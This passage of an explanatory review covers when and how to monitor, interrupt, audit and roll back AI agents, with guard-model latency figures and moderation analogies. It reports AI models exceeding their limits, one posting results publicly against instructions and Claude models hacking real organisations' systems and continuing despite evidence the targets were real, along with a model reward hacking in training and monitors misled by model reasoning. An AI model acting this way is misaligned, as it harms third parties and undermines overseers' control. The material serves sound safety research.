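Vasudev and colleagues suggest measuring these rates before deployment by running about 50 tasks with and without the monitor. In their trial on household chores, Qwen-3-8B failed 89 percent of the time, and interruptions rescued about 12 percent of the failures and spoiled about 56 percent of the successes. With these rates, the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points, and the full test showed a smaller improvement. However, an agent that succeeds 11 percent of the time completes only five or six of 50 tasks, so a single pass gives a very rough estimate of how many successes the monitor would spoil.

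Most of the damage came from interrupting too early. In every HotPotQA run that an interruption spoiled, the interruption came at the very start, when the agent was about to answer correctly. After the harness undid that first action, the agent often dropped the right answer and started an unnecessary search, which triggered more interruptions until the allowance ran out.

A better critic wouldn't have solved this. In one comparison on HotPotQA, the success rate was 57 percent with no interruptions, 51 percent with the critic, and 49 percent when the harness interrupted at random as often as the critic did. Interrupting only the runs that were going to fail would have raised success by an estimated 4.0 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the model. More detailed warnings didn't reliably help either. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 36.7 to 24.7 percent when the harness explained the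 suspected problem instead of giving a generic warning.

They recommend instead letting the agent finish the task twice and keeping the better result. With a perfect judge choosing between the results, this would have added 6.7 to 11.0 points. It works for answering questions because the unused answer has no effect. But a shop couldn't let its agent issue a refund this way unless both attempts ran in a simulation first.

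These experiments tested simple interventions on three models, and other interventions or models may give better results. The experiments also measured completed tasks, not harm prevented. If the harness ends a run instead of correcting it, *r* is zero, so the success rate can only stay the same or fall. Only the harm prevented or the computing time saved can justify ending a run.

### Agreeing on the right moment

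Researchers need examples of when an agent should have been interrupted to train or test a monitor, but people may disagree about which moments qualify. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) had three trained annotators read a recorded run in which a coding agent took 56 actions to fix a bug. The annotators used the same written instructions to mark the actions where somebody should have made the agent pause, reconsider its approach or clarify what it was unsure about.

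The three annotators marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. Only six actions were marked by two annotators, and none by all three. Their agreement was 0.047, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also differed on what kind of interruption the agent needed, and one of them never asked for a pause.

This is a small study, and it counts two people as disagreeing even if they marked neighbouring actions. The agent also eventually fixed the bug, so it may not have needed interrupting. Still, the result is a reason to distrust a monitor's score if it depends on one person's opinion of when to step in. Language models were no more consistent than people. Claude judged the same run twice under identical settings and called for the agent to reconsider 6 times in one pass and 13 in the other.

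When to interrupt is easier to decide for a harmful action than for an agent that is merely struggling, because the interruption has to come before the harm. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, trained a guard model to meet that deadline. StepSafe reads each proposed action before the agent runs it and chooses whether to continue, ask for clarification or stop. This makes it a pre-action check, but it also takes the whole run so far into account, and the task pauses when it asks a question.

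For training, the researchers had a language model mark three points in each harmful run: the first visible sign of risk, the step that breaks a rule, and the last step at which an intervention can still prevent the harm. Suppose the shop's agent copies down the wrong order number, which is the first sign of risk. It then opens another customer's record, which breaks the shop's rules. Finally, it emails that customer's address to the person who complained, and blocking that email is the last chance to prevent the harm.

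StepSafe earned points according to where it was in the run.

| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sign of risk, or in a harmless run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| After the first sign, before the rule is broken | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the step that breaks the rule | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between that step and the last preventable one | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

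In the example, StepSafe would do best to ask about the order number or, if it didn't, to stop the agent from opening the record. Even if it missed both chances, it would earn a point for stopping the email. During training, the model gave several answers at the same point in a run, and each answer's score was compared with the others'. A mistake at the end of a run therefore didn't count against a correct decision to continue at the beginning.

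Most steps in a run are harmless, so the researchers gave the harmless steps and the risky ones equal total weight. They also had the model write rules from its own false alarms, each explaining why something that looked suspicious was acceptable. They kept a rule only if it cleared at least half of the false alarms tested and none of the known violations they checked it against.

StepSafe was then tested on 4,033 recorded runs from five collections. A harmful run counted as missed if the monitor hadn't intervened by the last preventable step.

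| Monitor | Harmful runs missed | Harmless runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, without this training | 33.3% | 35.9% |
| StepGuard, an earlier step-by-step monitor | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |

The smaller StepSafe missed fewer harmful runs and interrupted fewer harmless ones than the earlier monitor. The larger StepSafe missed about as many harmful runs as Claude Sonnet 5 but interrupted more than twice as many harmless ones. ShieldAgent missed by far the fewest harmful runs, but only because it interrupted nearly two thirds of the harmless ones.

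In the 1,260 harmful runs checked for timing, the smaller StepSafe first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.7 percent and one step earlier in 29.4 percent. The researchers count both as timely because they let the agent do as much harmless work as possible. But an alarm at the last preventable step leaves no room for delay, so it is reliable only if the action waits for the verdict.

Because the runs were recordings, nobody answered StepSafe's questions and no agent had to continue after an interruption, so the test didn't measure the disruption that Vasudev and colleagues found. Suppose 20 of the shop's 1,000 runs are harmful. At the measured rates, the larger StepSafe would catch about 16 of them in time and interrupt about 247 of the 980 harmless ones. Staff would need about four hours to deal with those 247 interruptions if each were a question they could answer in a minute.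 If each interruption ended the run instead, about a quarter of the shop's ordinary customers would have to start again.

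## Reviewing and repairing after the task is done

Suppose the shop's agent handles 300 refund requests overnight, and in the morning an employee finds that it refunded one customer 400 dollars for a 40-dollar kettle. It is too late to stop the payment, but staff can still ask the customer to return the extra 360 dollars. They can also check the other 299 refunds for the same error, then find out why the agent got the amount wrong and fix the cause before the next night.

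In a 2026 risk update, Anthropic said that if one of its internal agents misbehaved, it expected its staff to undo the consequences, look for similar actions and undo those too, and then change its security, monitoring and training to prevent a repeat. It had not evaluated how well such investigations work.

A delay affects each use differently. The money gets harder to recover once the customer has spent it. If the agent sent somebody's address to a stranger, the person whose address was sent can't take precautions until the shop tells them. Fixing the cause a day late does no harm unless the agent repeats the mistake in the meantime.

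### What the log has to record

Suppose the agent overpaid for the kettle because of an incorrect note it had saved in its long-term memory weeks earlier. According to the note, one supplier's price list leaves off the last zero, so the agent multiplied the kettle's price by ten.

| Purpose | What the log must hold | In the kettle case |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the run's effects | Each call that took effect, its exact arguments, the value it replaced, and the reference number from the outside system | The payment reference, so that staff reverse the right payment |
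| Find who was affected | What the agent read, what it sent to whom, and which stored notes influenced each action | Every refund that relied on the faulty note |
| Prevent a repeat | The model's full input at each step, the versions of the model, instructions and tools, and any errors in the harness | The run in which the agent wrote the note, and what it had just read |

The harness has to record most of this while the agent is working. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. It points out that if the log doesn't link an action to the stored information behind it, a reviewer can see what the memory contains now but not which entry led to a past payment. Deleting the faulty note may not be enough, because a summary the agent wrote from it can remain and cause more overpayments.

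Reviewing only the agents' messages can also lead a developer to the wrong cause. Wang and colleagues, who also reported the case of the renamed chat account, scanned the raw records of 58 failed runs by one team of agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had cut off the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. People had earlier labelled each run with the agent they held responsible, and in 21 of the 25 they chose an agent other than the coordinator. A developer who followed those labels would have tried to improve an agent when the immediate problem was in the harness.

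### GoEx: act first, validate afterwards

The idea of checking a language-model agent's outcomes instead of its proposals goes back to *GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The paper argued that people find it hard to predict what generated code will do, but much easier to judge the result once it has run. It compared this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe. It accepted that some work, such as an audit report, needs a check on the process as well.

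Running an action before anyone has approved it is risky. The GoEx software provides a way to undo the action if one exists. Otherwise, it limits how much damage the agent can do, an approach called damage confinement.

To undo a call to an outside service, GoEx first checks a table of known reversals. If the table has no entry, a language model writes a reverse call and GoEx records whether it worked, so the model should be wrong at most once about each kind of call. One mistake may be acceptable for a chat message but not for a large payment, so developers can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to calls they know how to reverse.

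For databases, the user can choose between two ways to undo a change. In the first, the change takes effect immediately, and the model writes an operation to reverse it. GoEx can test that operation on a small imitation of the database before anyone relies on it. In the second, GoEx runs the change inside a database transaction and keeps the transaction open until the user approves the result or rolls it back. This makes the undo dependable, but other people may have to wait for the transaction to finish before they can change the same data.

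Keeping the transaction open also delays the commit until the user has inspected the finished result. This makes it a pre-action check rather than a repair, but with better evidence because the user can see what the agent did. Only the first method is strictly after-the-fact review.

GoEx confines damage by limiting the agent's access. If a user asks the agent to send a Slack message, it gets the credentials for Slack but not for the user's bank. GoEx decides which credentials to release by looking for the name of the service in the request. This can't stop the agent from sending the message to the wrong person. The shop's refund agent needs access to the payment system, so the shop would need a narrower limit, such as a maximum sum per refund.

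### Saved state, staged changes and compensation

Newer systems build on the same ideas. Some save the state of the agent and its surroundings so they can restore it later. Others stage changes, holding them in a draft area until someone approves them. For effects that have already left the system, they use compensating actions, much as an exchange cancels a completed trade.

An agent that is returned to a saved state also forgets what it learned from its mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves both the environment and the agent's context before every action. When a reviewing model judges that the agent has gone wrong, the system looks for the latest saved point without the obstacle, to keep as much good work as possible. It restores the environment and the context together but keeps a separate memory of lessons that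 it never rolls back.

Suppose the shop's agent is updating prices from a spreadsheet and misreads "39,50" as $3,950. After the restore, the agent should remember that the spreadsheet uses commas for decimals, but not that it updated the first 200 prices, because the restore has undone those updates. On three benchmarks, the system improved average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points. It works only where the software can restore the environment, so it wouldn't help with a payment.

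Staging avoids the need for an undo. If the software holds back all of a task's changes, as Cordon does, a person can approve them together instead of approving each command separately. But staging doesn't suit work that depends on a reply. If the agent has to ask a supplier whether a part is in stock, it can't continue while the software holds the question back.

Relatively little research covers this kind of repair. Of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 include any rollback mechanism. Those 27 include mechanisms for correcting the agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. The last kind is the rarest. The survey concentrates on agents with long-term memory and isn't presented as complete, so it shows where researchers have focused,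 not how many commercial products can undo an action.

### An exchange that fails at the third step

Suppose a customer wants to exchange a 40-dollar kettle for a 60-dollar one. The agent has to reserve the new kettle, charge the 20-dollar difference, book a courier and send a confirmation. The first two steps succeed, but the courier company rejects the booking because it doesn't deliver to the customer's address.

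| Step | Situation after the failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve the kettle in the stock database | The shop can't sell that kettle to anyone else | Release the reservation |
| 2. Charge 20 dollars to the customer's card | The payment has gone through | Refund it, using the payment reference |
| 3. Book the courier | The courier company has no booking | None needed |
| 4. Email a confirmation | The agent hasn't started | None needed |

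A transaction could cancel all the steps together if a single database held everything, but here the stock, the card and the courier belong to three organisations, and no transaction covers them all. Restoring the shop's database would release the kettle but would not return the customer's 20 dollars.

The harness therefore has to compensate step by step, usually starting with the most recent effect. It refunds the 20 dollars and then releases the kettle. If it released the kettle first and the refund then failed, the customer would have paid towards a kettle that somebody else could buy. The harness should release only this reservation. Restoring an old copy of the stock table could erase other sales. Afterwards the stock is correct and the customer has the money back, but both the charge and the refund appear on the card statement.

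The repair can fail too. If the refund request times out, the harness has to check with the payment company whether the refund went through before trying again. If the company can't confirm either way, a staff member has to take over.

With staging, the same failure would have been easier to repair. The agent could reserve the kettle, place a hold on the card, which sets the money aside without taking it, and ask the courier company whether it serves the address. A member of staff would then review the complete exchange. Once they approved it, the harness would book the courier, take the payment and send the email, in that order. If the courier company rejected the address, only the hold and the reservation would need to be released. The hold could still expire after approval but before the harness took the payment, for example, but the email would not have been sent yet, and a courier booking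 is easier to cancel than an email.

### Why a restored agent can pay twice

Restoring an agent's saved context doesn't undo its payments, and neither does rewinding a model's text after an alarm. If the harness saves the context after the agent reserves a kettle for a customer, and the computer crashes just after the card payment, the restored agent will charge the customer again because the saved context doesn't include the payment.

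Wang and colleagues note that agents restored by current software can repeat payments. An attacker who could force a restore could cause these repeats deliberately.

Ordinary software protects against repeated payments with an idempotency key, a unique label attached to each request. If the payment company receives two requests with the same key, it carries out only one. This works when a program resends exactly the same request. But after a restore, a language model writes the request again and may describe the charge differently. If the harness calculates the key from the text of the request, different wording produces a different key, and the payment company treats the request as a new payment.

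A safer harness would create the key before the first attempt and tie it to the purpose of the payment, such as "price difference for the exchange on order 5512". It would store the key outside the saved state, along with a list of effects that have already happened. After a restore, it would look up the payment and add the result to the agent's context before the agent continues. The purpose has to be specific enough to tell separate charges apart. Otherwise, if the customer exchanged two kettles from the same order, the payment company might ignore the second charge even though it was correct.

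### When a restore brings the mistake back

A restore may not fix the problem, even when there are no outside effects to worry about. In their November 2026 study of 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues estimated that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the fault had spread to information shared by several agents, and restoring one agent wouldn't have corrected it.

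In these same runs, the median fault entered 18 percent of the way through, and 72 percent of the runs contained contrary evidence. The agents responded to a suspected problem in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again. Four of these responses removed part of the faulty information, and none removed all of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, and the agent ended up in the same loop.

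These findings support using a reviewer who reads the evidence that the agents overlooked. The researchers estimated that an independent judge of this kind could have caught the fault in 74 percent of the runs. But the annotations came from a model, Claude, and the researchers didn't measure how often people would agree with them. They also didn't rerun any of the tasks to see whether a restore or a judge would have saved them. In 92 of the runs, no action affected a shared or outside system, so the study provides little evidence about repairing real payments or messages.

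Repair also needs to address the cause of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how staff noticed during training that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. They discarded three days of training and went back to a version saved before the behaviour appeared. They also changed the training tasks, because the model could otherwise have learned the same behaviour again.

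### What laboratories found in finished runs

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of what their models did in runs that staff examined afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The model also posted them on a public code-sharing site, as part of a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

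After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replay is a useful test but not a conclusive one, because the model doesn't always act the same way twice and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct every situation exactly. OpenAI doesn't report the usual delay between an action and its review.

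In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during simulated hacking exercises. A configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

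The earliest of these three incidents dated from April, so evidence of it had been in the records for about three months when Anthropic started its search on 23 July. Anthropic had identified all three by the next day and sent out notices on 27 July. The two organisations it reached first hadn't noticed anything and might never have found out without the search.

Until then, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test records, which is a poor way to find rare events. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500. A random sample of 1 percent would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of those runs.

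The July search was also incomplete because it missed a group of runs that had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of these, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

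Anthropic also had to revise its explanation. In July it attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Its researchers later restarted the models from points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers strengthened the evidence that the environment was real, one model, Claude Mythos 5, largely kept attacking until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. The researchers couldn't have run this test with a log of only the models' actions and explanations.

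The main change for future tests was to move the check earlier. Anthropic built a classifier that, when it detects an attempt to escape a test environment, blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In tests on the recorded incidents, Anthropic found that its live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Its new after-the-fact monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because their input included the model's reasoning, which led them to treat the environment as simulated.

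## How much delay each kind of check adds

A blocking check holds up every action it inspects, including the harmless ones. The delay it adds to a task is

*T* = *n* × *t* + *n* × *e* × *h*

where *n* is the number of tool calls checked, *t* is the time per check, *e* is the share of calls that the check passes to a person, and *h* is how long that person takes to answer.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the first part of this sum in *StepGuard*. Their guard model, the earlier step-by-step monitor in StepSafe's test, reads each proposed call along with the run so far and writes a short analysis and a verdict. On AgentDojo, it checked an average of 4.22 calls per task at 599.9 milliseconds each, or about 2.5 seconds per task. That was 7.24 percent of the total task time, so an average task took about 35 seconds.

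No person had to approve anything in that test. The table adds an assumed share of calls that go to a person, who answers in 30 seconds if they are watching the screen or in 10 minutes if they are doing something else.

| Share of calls sent to a person | Average delay per task, 30-second answers | Average delay per task, 10-minute answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| 1% | 3.8 s | 28 s |
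| 5% | 8.9 s | 129 s |
| 10% | 15 s | 256 s |

On average, waiting for a human adds more delay than the guard model itself once *e* × *h* exceeds *t*. If the human answers in 30 seconds, the threshold is 2 percent of calls escalated. If answers take 10 minutes, it is one call in a thousand. The delay is also uneven across tasks. When 5 percent of calls are escalated, about four tasks in five wait only the guard model's 2.5 seconds, and the rest wait at least 10 minutes if the person is away.

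A rate of 5 percent is plausible for needless questions alone. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a guard model to choose between running an action, refusing it and asking a person. It sent a person 5.05 percent of the actions that should have run without a question. On an email service missing from its training data, the figure was 16.5 percent. With 30-second answers and StepGuard's 4.22 calls per task, the average wait for a person would rise from about 6 to 21 seconds per task. An operator can lower the rate by changing one threshold, but the guard then runs more actions it should have asked about.

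The formula leaves out the time an agent spends trying again after a refusal. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a guard that returns written feedback so the agent can revise its plan. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the average time per step rose from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, including checks and revisions. The longest delay was 24.17 seconds, and long delays mostly came from long contexts and repeated attempts.

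### From under a millisecond to 23 seconds

A fixed rule needs no model, so it adds almost no delay. *AgentWall* (2026) measured this delay for a set of rules that protect a user's own computer from an agent. A guard model reads its input, then runs another pass for every token it writes. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber keeps the delay short with a guard that answers in a single token. The slowest designs rely on longer reasoning or several model calls. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed three of these on simulated household robots.

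| Check | Output | Delay | Unit | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWall | Result of fixed rules | 0.2 ms | Per decision, average | macOS computer |
| Persona Guardrail | 1 token | 19–25 ms | Per model call, median | One accelerator, network time excluded |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 tokens | 0.15 s | Per agent step | One NVIDIA A40 |
| StepGuard | 196 tokens | 0.60 s | Per tool call, average | GPU not stated |
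| Safety Sentry | 78 tokens | 1.57 s | Per agent step | One NVIDIA A40 |
| RoboGuard | Rules adapted to each scene by a model | 7.59 s | Per simulated episode, average | GPT-4o plans the robot's actions |
| MADRA | Verdict after a debate between models | 9.72 s | Per simulated episode, average | Same |
| RoboSafe | Reasoning about every movement | 22.81 s | Per simulated episode, average | Same |

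These figures aren't directly comparable. An episode can contain many actions, so 22.81 seconds per episode isn't 15 times as slow as 1.57 seconds per step. Hardware and serving software also affect the delay. StepGuard generates two and a half times as many tokens as Safety Sentry in less than half the time, although both models have about 4 billion parameters.

An inefficient set-up can cancel a small model's speed advantage. In *Parallax* (2026), a small classifier took a median of 1.9 seconds per check, while the same system's language-model check, which called Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet, took 2.1 seconds. The classifier was slow mainly because its software had to start up. Such classifiers typically need 10 to 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

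The comparison between Llama Guard 3 and Safety Sentry is fairer because both ran on the same type of GPU and checked the same 277 steps. The agent itself, running on GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds per step, so Safety Sentry added about 42 percent to that time and Llama Guard 3 about 4 percent. Safety Sentry takes longer, but it also gives a reason and, when it refers a decision to a person, a question. Llama Guard 3 gives only a label, so the person has to work out the problem from the record.

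If the check escalates 5 percent of calls, the extra 1.42 seconds per call saves time overall only if the explanation saves the person more than 28 seconds per question. A harness could avoid some of this delay by running an approved action as soon as the decision appears, because Safety Sentry reasons first, then outputs its decision, then writes the explanation for the user.

Uber's guard is fast partly because the server can reuse most of its work from earlier requests. About 93 percent of the guard's input is instructions and policy, which stay the same from one request to the next. Uber also rejects prompts over a length limit, which removes 2.1 percent of traffic. A guard that reads an agent's whole run would often have much more new text to process.

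A smaller model can be slower or reject many legitimate requests. In an earlier comparison at Uber, the chosen model took a median of 95 milliseconds. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. An 8-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters took 170 milliseconds. A 3-billion-parameter model took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49 to 67 percent of legitimate requests.

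RoboSafe, the slowest guard in the robot tests, prevented the most harm but also interfered the most with harmless work. It reduced the share of attacks that caused the intended harm from 47.7 to 5.8 percent, but it interfered with 91 percent of harmless instructions. Guards that made one call to a specially trained model took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per episode.

A fast check can still stop a robot late. AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules just before each movement, took 0.00 seconds per episode after rounding, but by the time it intervened, the robot had planned the task and carried out part of it. The episodes it stopped lasted 51 to 115 percent as long as the same tasks without a guard. Episodes stopped by Llama Guard, which read only the text of the instruction before planning began, lasted 2 to 6 percent as long.

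### Checking fewer calls

An operator can reduce *n* by checking only the calls that could do harm. In the shop, checking the order lookup, the refund and the email at StepGuard's speed would take 1.8 seconds, while checking only the refund and the email would take 1.2 seconds. But the unchecked lookup could bring another customer's details into the agent's context, and the email check would have to catch them before the email was sent.

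*PolicyGuard* (2026) takes this approach on simulated airline tasks, where a second model checks calls that change data. The checks added about one or two cents per task, depending on the model. The paper notes that its per-call delay figures leave out blocked calls, because it times each check from the call to the tool's result, and a blocked call has no result. Only the task's total duration includes the time spent on blocked calls.

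The other saving comes from running a cheap check first and an expensive one only when needed. If the cheap check takes *t₁*, the expensive one takes *t₂*, and the cheap one passes on a share *q* of calls, the average time per call is

*t* = *t₁* + *q* × *t₂*

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) first checks where the information in a call came from, which takes less than 10 milliseconds per run and settles about 97 percent of decisions. A language model on two NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPUs judges the remaining 3.1 percent, at 1.2 seconds each. An average run has two actions to judge, so sending both to the model would take 2.40 seconds. With the fast checks first, the average is 0.073 seconds. Roughly 6 percent of runs still wait for the model at least once, and the rest have almost no delay.

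As in Claude Code's auto mode, a harmful action that the first check approves never reaches the second.

### Letting the agent work during the check

Running a check in parallel with the agent can eliminate the delay, but OpenAI warns in the documentation for its agent toolkit that the agent may act before the check finishes. In blocking mode, the toolkit finishes the check before it calls the model. OpenAI recommends blocking when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work.

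Suppose a shop's check on a customer's message takes 1.6 seconds. The agent's model takes 1 second to request a refund, and the payment system takes another 0.3 seconds to record it. The shop could wait for the check to finish before starting the agent, run both at the same time, or run both at the same time but hold the refund until the check finishes.

| | Blocking check | Parallel check | Parallel check, refund held |
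|---|---|---|---|
| Model starts work | 1.6 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| Model requests the refund | 2.6 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Refund recorded, if the message is harmless | 2.9 s | 1.3 s | 1.9 s |
| Result, if the check flags the message | No refund | Refund recorded 0.3 s before the alarm | No refund |

Holding only the refund prevents the same payment as the blocking check, and an honest customer gets the money a second sooner. The developer would make the refund tool wait for the check's result, much as the order-cancelling tool in OpenAI's example waits for a person's approval. Meanwhile, the model can read the order and draft a reply. If the check flags the message, the shop has wasted some computing but hasn't paid the refund.

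This works only if the harness holds every call that could have an outside effect, including web fetches.

A longer hold also gives the facts more time to change, so the harness has to check them again when it releases the action. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared ways of rechecking on a PostgreSQL database. One method refuses the action if the record's version has changed since the agent read it. This method blocked 80 percent of actions when the change was harmless. In the shop, it could refuse a refund because an employee had added a note to the order.

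Testing the specific conditions for the action, such as whether the order is still unrefunded, blocked no harmless cases and prevented every unsafe write that broke a stated condition. But it missed all five additional hazards that the stated conditions didn't cover. For example, if a shop forgot to require a valid return, this method wouldn't stop the refund when an employee cancelled the return during the hold.

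### One check just before the reply

Another way to limit the delay is to check the run only once, as *AgentDoG 1.5* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes. While the agent works, a proxy (software that sits between the agent and the user) records the agent's tool calls, their results and the draft reply. The harness then holds the reply until the guard model has judged the whole run.

They give two reasons for this choice. A long task can involve dozens or hundreds of tool calls, and the delay from checking each one would add up. Agent products also differ in where developers can insert checks, but the widely used ones generally allow a check just before the reply.

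A single check at the end of a task can take several seconds. The paper stresses that the guard produces its first token in under a second, but the user has to wait for the guard to write an analysis and then its judgement. The reported token counts and speeds imply that each check takes about 8 to 10.5 seconds with the 4-billion-parameter version and about 5 with the smallest. StepGuard could check 13 calls in 8 seconds, though the two sets of timings come from different set-ups. Checking every call could therefore be faster than checking once at the end for a short task like the shop's refund, but StepGuard would add about a minute to a task with 100 calls.

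The larger drawback is that the check runs too late to prevent some harms. By then, the shop's agent may have paid the wrong amount, emailed a stranger, overwritten a record or sent data to an outside website. Blocking the reply reverses none of this, and can make matters worse if the reply would have told the customer about a mistaken payment.

The tests focused on harm the reply itself could cause, such as revealing private content. The researchers kept only 35 cases from one collection of attacks, because many of the others did their harm through side effects before the reply. The 4-billion-parameter guard reduced unsafe replies in those cases from 33 to 15. On a set of 260 attempts to extract hidden instructions and similar information, it reduced them from 109 to 70.

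In a third set, a case counted as unsafe if the reply indicated that a harmful financial action was complete. The guard reduced the number of unsafe cases from 9 to 3 out of 16. Blocking such a reply improves the score, but a real payment would still have gone through.

Uber's guard checks the customer's request before the agent starts and the reply before the customer sees it. Both checks block, and at the guard's median speed they add about 0.05 seconds of model time in total. The guard has a similar gap because, as Pal and colleagues state, it doesn't inspect the actions in between. An agent that receives an acceptable request and writes an acceptable reply could still refund the wrong order.

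Liu and colleagues accept that their check can't prevent earlier side effects. They recommend combining it with checks on selected tool calls, limits on what the agent may do, and human approval for high-risk actions. In the shop, the refund and the email would each have to wait until they passed a check, and the chat reply would get a final check.

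## What content moderation shows about timing

Most of the evidence on agent checks comes from benchmarks, recorded runs and paid testers. Social media companies have tried similar checks on hundreds of thousands of ordinary users. A platform can check a post before it appears, cut off a live stream while people are watching, or take a post down later. Researchers have tested the early checks in large randomised experiments, but the evidence on later checks comes mostly from individual incidents and mathematical models.

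### Reddit's check on unfinished posts

Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. One subreddit accepts only titles that end with a question mark. After a user submits a post, a program called AutoModerator can remove it if it breaks such a rule. Moderators then review many of these removals, along with posts that other users report.

Post Guidance applies the rules earlier, while the user is still writing. It compares the draft with text patterns the moderators chose. If the draft breaks a rule, it can show a message, block the post until the user fixes the problem, or both.

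*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 97,616 people in 33 subreddits. Anyone who opened the page for writing a post in one of these subreddits on a desktop computer in July and August 2023 entered the experiment. Reddit switched Post Guidance on for a random half of these people, and the researchers followed each person for 28 days.

| Outcome per user | Change with Post Guidance |
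|---|---|
| Posts started | −5.7% |
| Posts submitted | −13.0% |
| Posts that stayed up | +5.8% |
| Removals by AutoModerator | −34.9% |
| Removals by moderators | +2.7%, which could be chance |
| Reports from other users | −9.4% |

People submitted fewer posts, but more stayed up because the share that Reddit or its moderators removed fell from 56.5 to 47.3 percent. Some users evidently corrected posts that AutoModerator would otherwise have deleted. Moderators also had fewer reports and automatic removals to review.

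The number of posts that moderators removed themselves didn't fall, and the researchers suggest two reasons that may both be true. Some users learn that their post isn't allowed and give up, which leaves moderators with less to remove. Others change the post just enough to get past the pattern, for instance by putting a full stop inside a banned word. AutoModerator often uses similar patterns, so it misses the altered post too, and a moderator has to remove it by hand.

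To separate the two effects, the researchers looked only at people who had submitted at least one post. Among them, moderators removed 17.7 percent more posts from those with Post Guidance. Some users may have learned to avoid the filter, but the result doesn't prove this, because Post Guidance influenced who submitted a post and the two groups were no longer random. If casual users gave up at the first warning, the remaining users would be more persistent, and moderators might have removed more of their posts anyway. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison could be biased.

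They distinguish people who break a rule because they don't know it from people who break it deliberately. A message during drafting helps people who don't know the rule to comply, but it can also show deliberate rule-breakers what to disguise. For spam, they therefore recommend AutoModerator, which acts after submission. Users often don't notice that it has removed their post, so they learn less about how to evade it.

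The subreddits had volunteered or accepted an invitation, and two of the four researchers worked at Reddit, so other communities may see smaller benefits. Results varied widely, and subreddits that set more rules or had already relied heavily on AutoModerator saw larger gains.

### Asking people to reconsider

Twitter tested a gentler check that left the decision to the user. When someone tried to send a reply that a classifier rated as probably offensive, a prompt showed them the text and let them send, edit or delete it. Nobody else could see the reply until the user sent it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week experiment with 219,052 users, half of whom never got the prompt.

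Users sent 69 percent of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22 percent and cancelled 9 percent. Of 100 revised replies that the researchers compared with the originals, 37 were less offensive, 60 were equally offensive and three were more offensive. In 18 of the 60, the user had only disguised a swear word, usually with asterisks. Overall, about 17 percent of prompts led users to cancel the reply or make it less offensive.

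Users in the prompted group sent 6.4 percent fewer offensive replies than those in the unprompted group, and their total number of replies didn't measurably change. The reduction is smaller than 17 percent partly because most offensive replies didn't trigger a prompt. Users in the unprompted group sent an average of 6.2 offensive replies each, but only about 2.1 would have qualified for one, in part because Twitter limited prompts to two per person per day.

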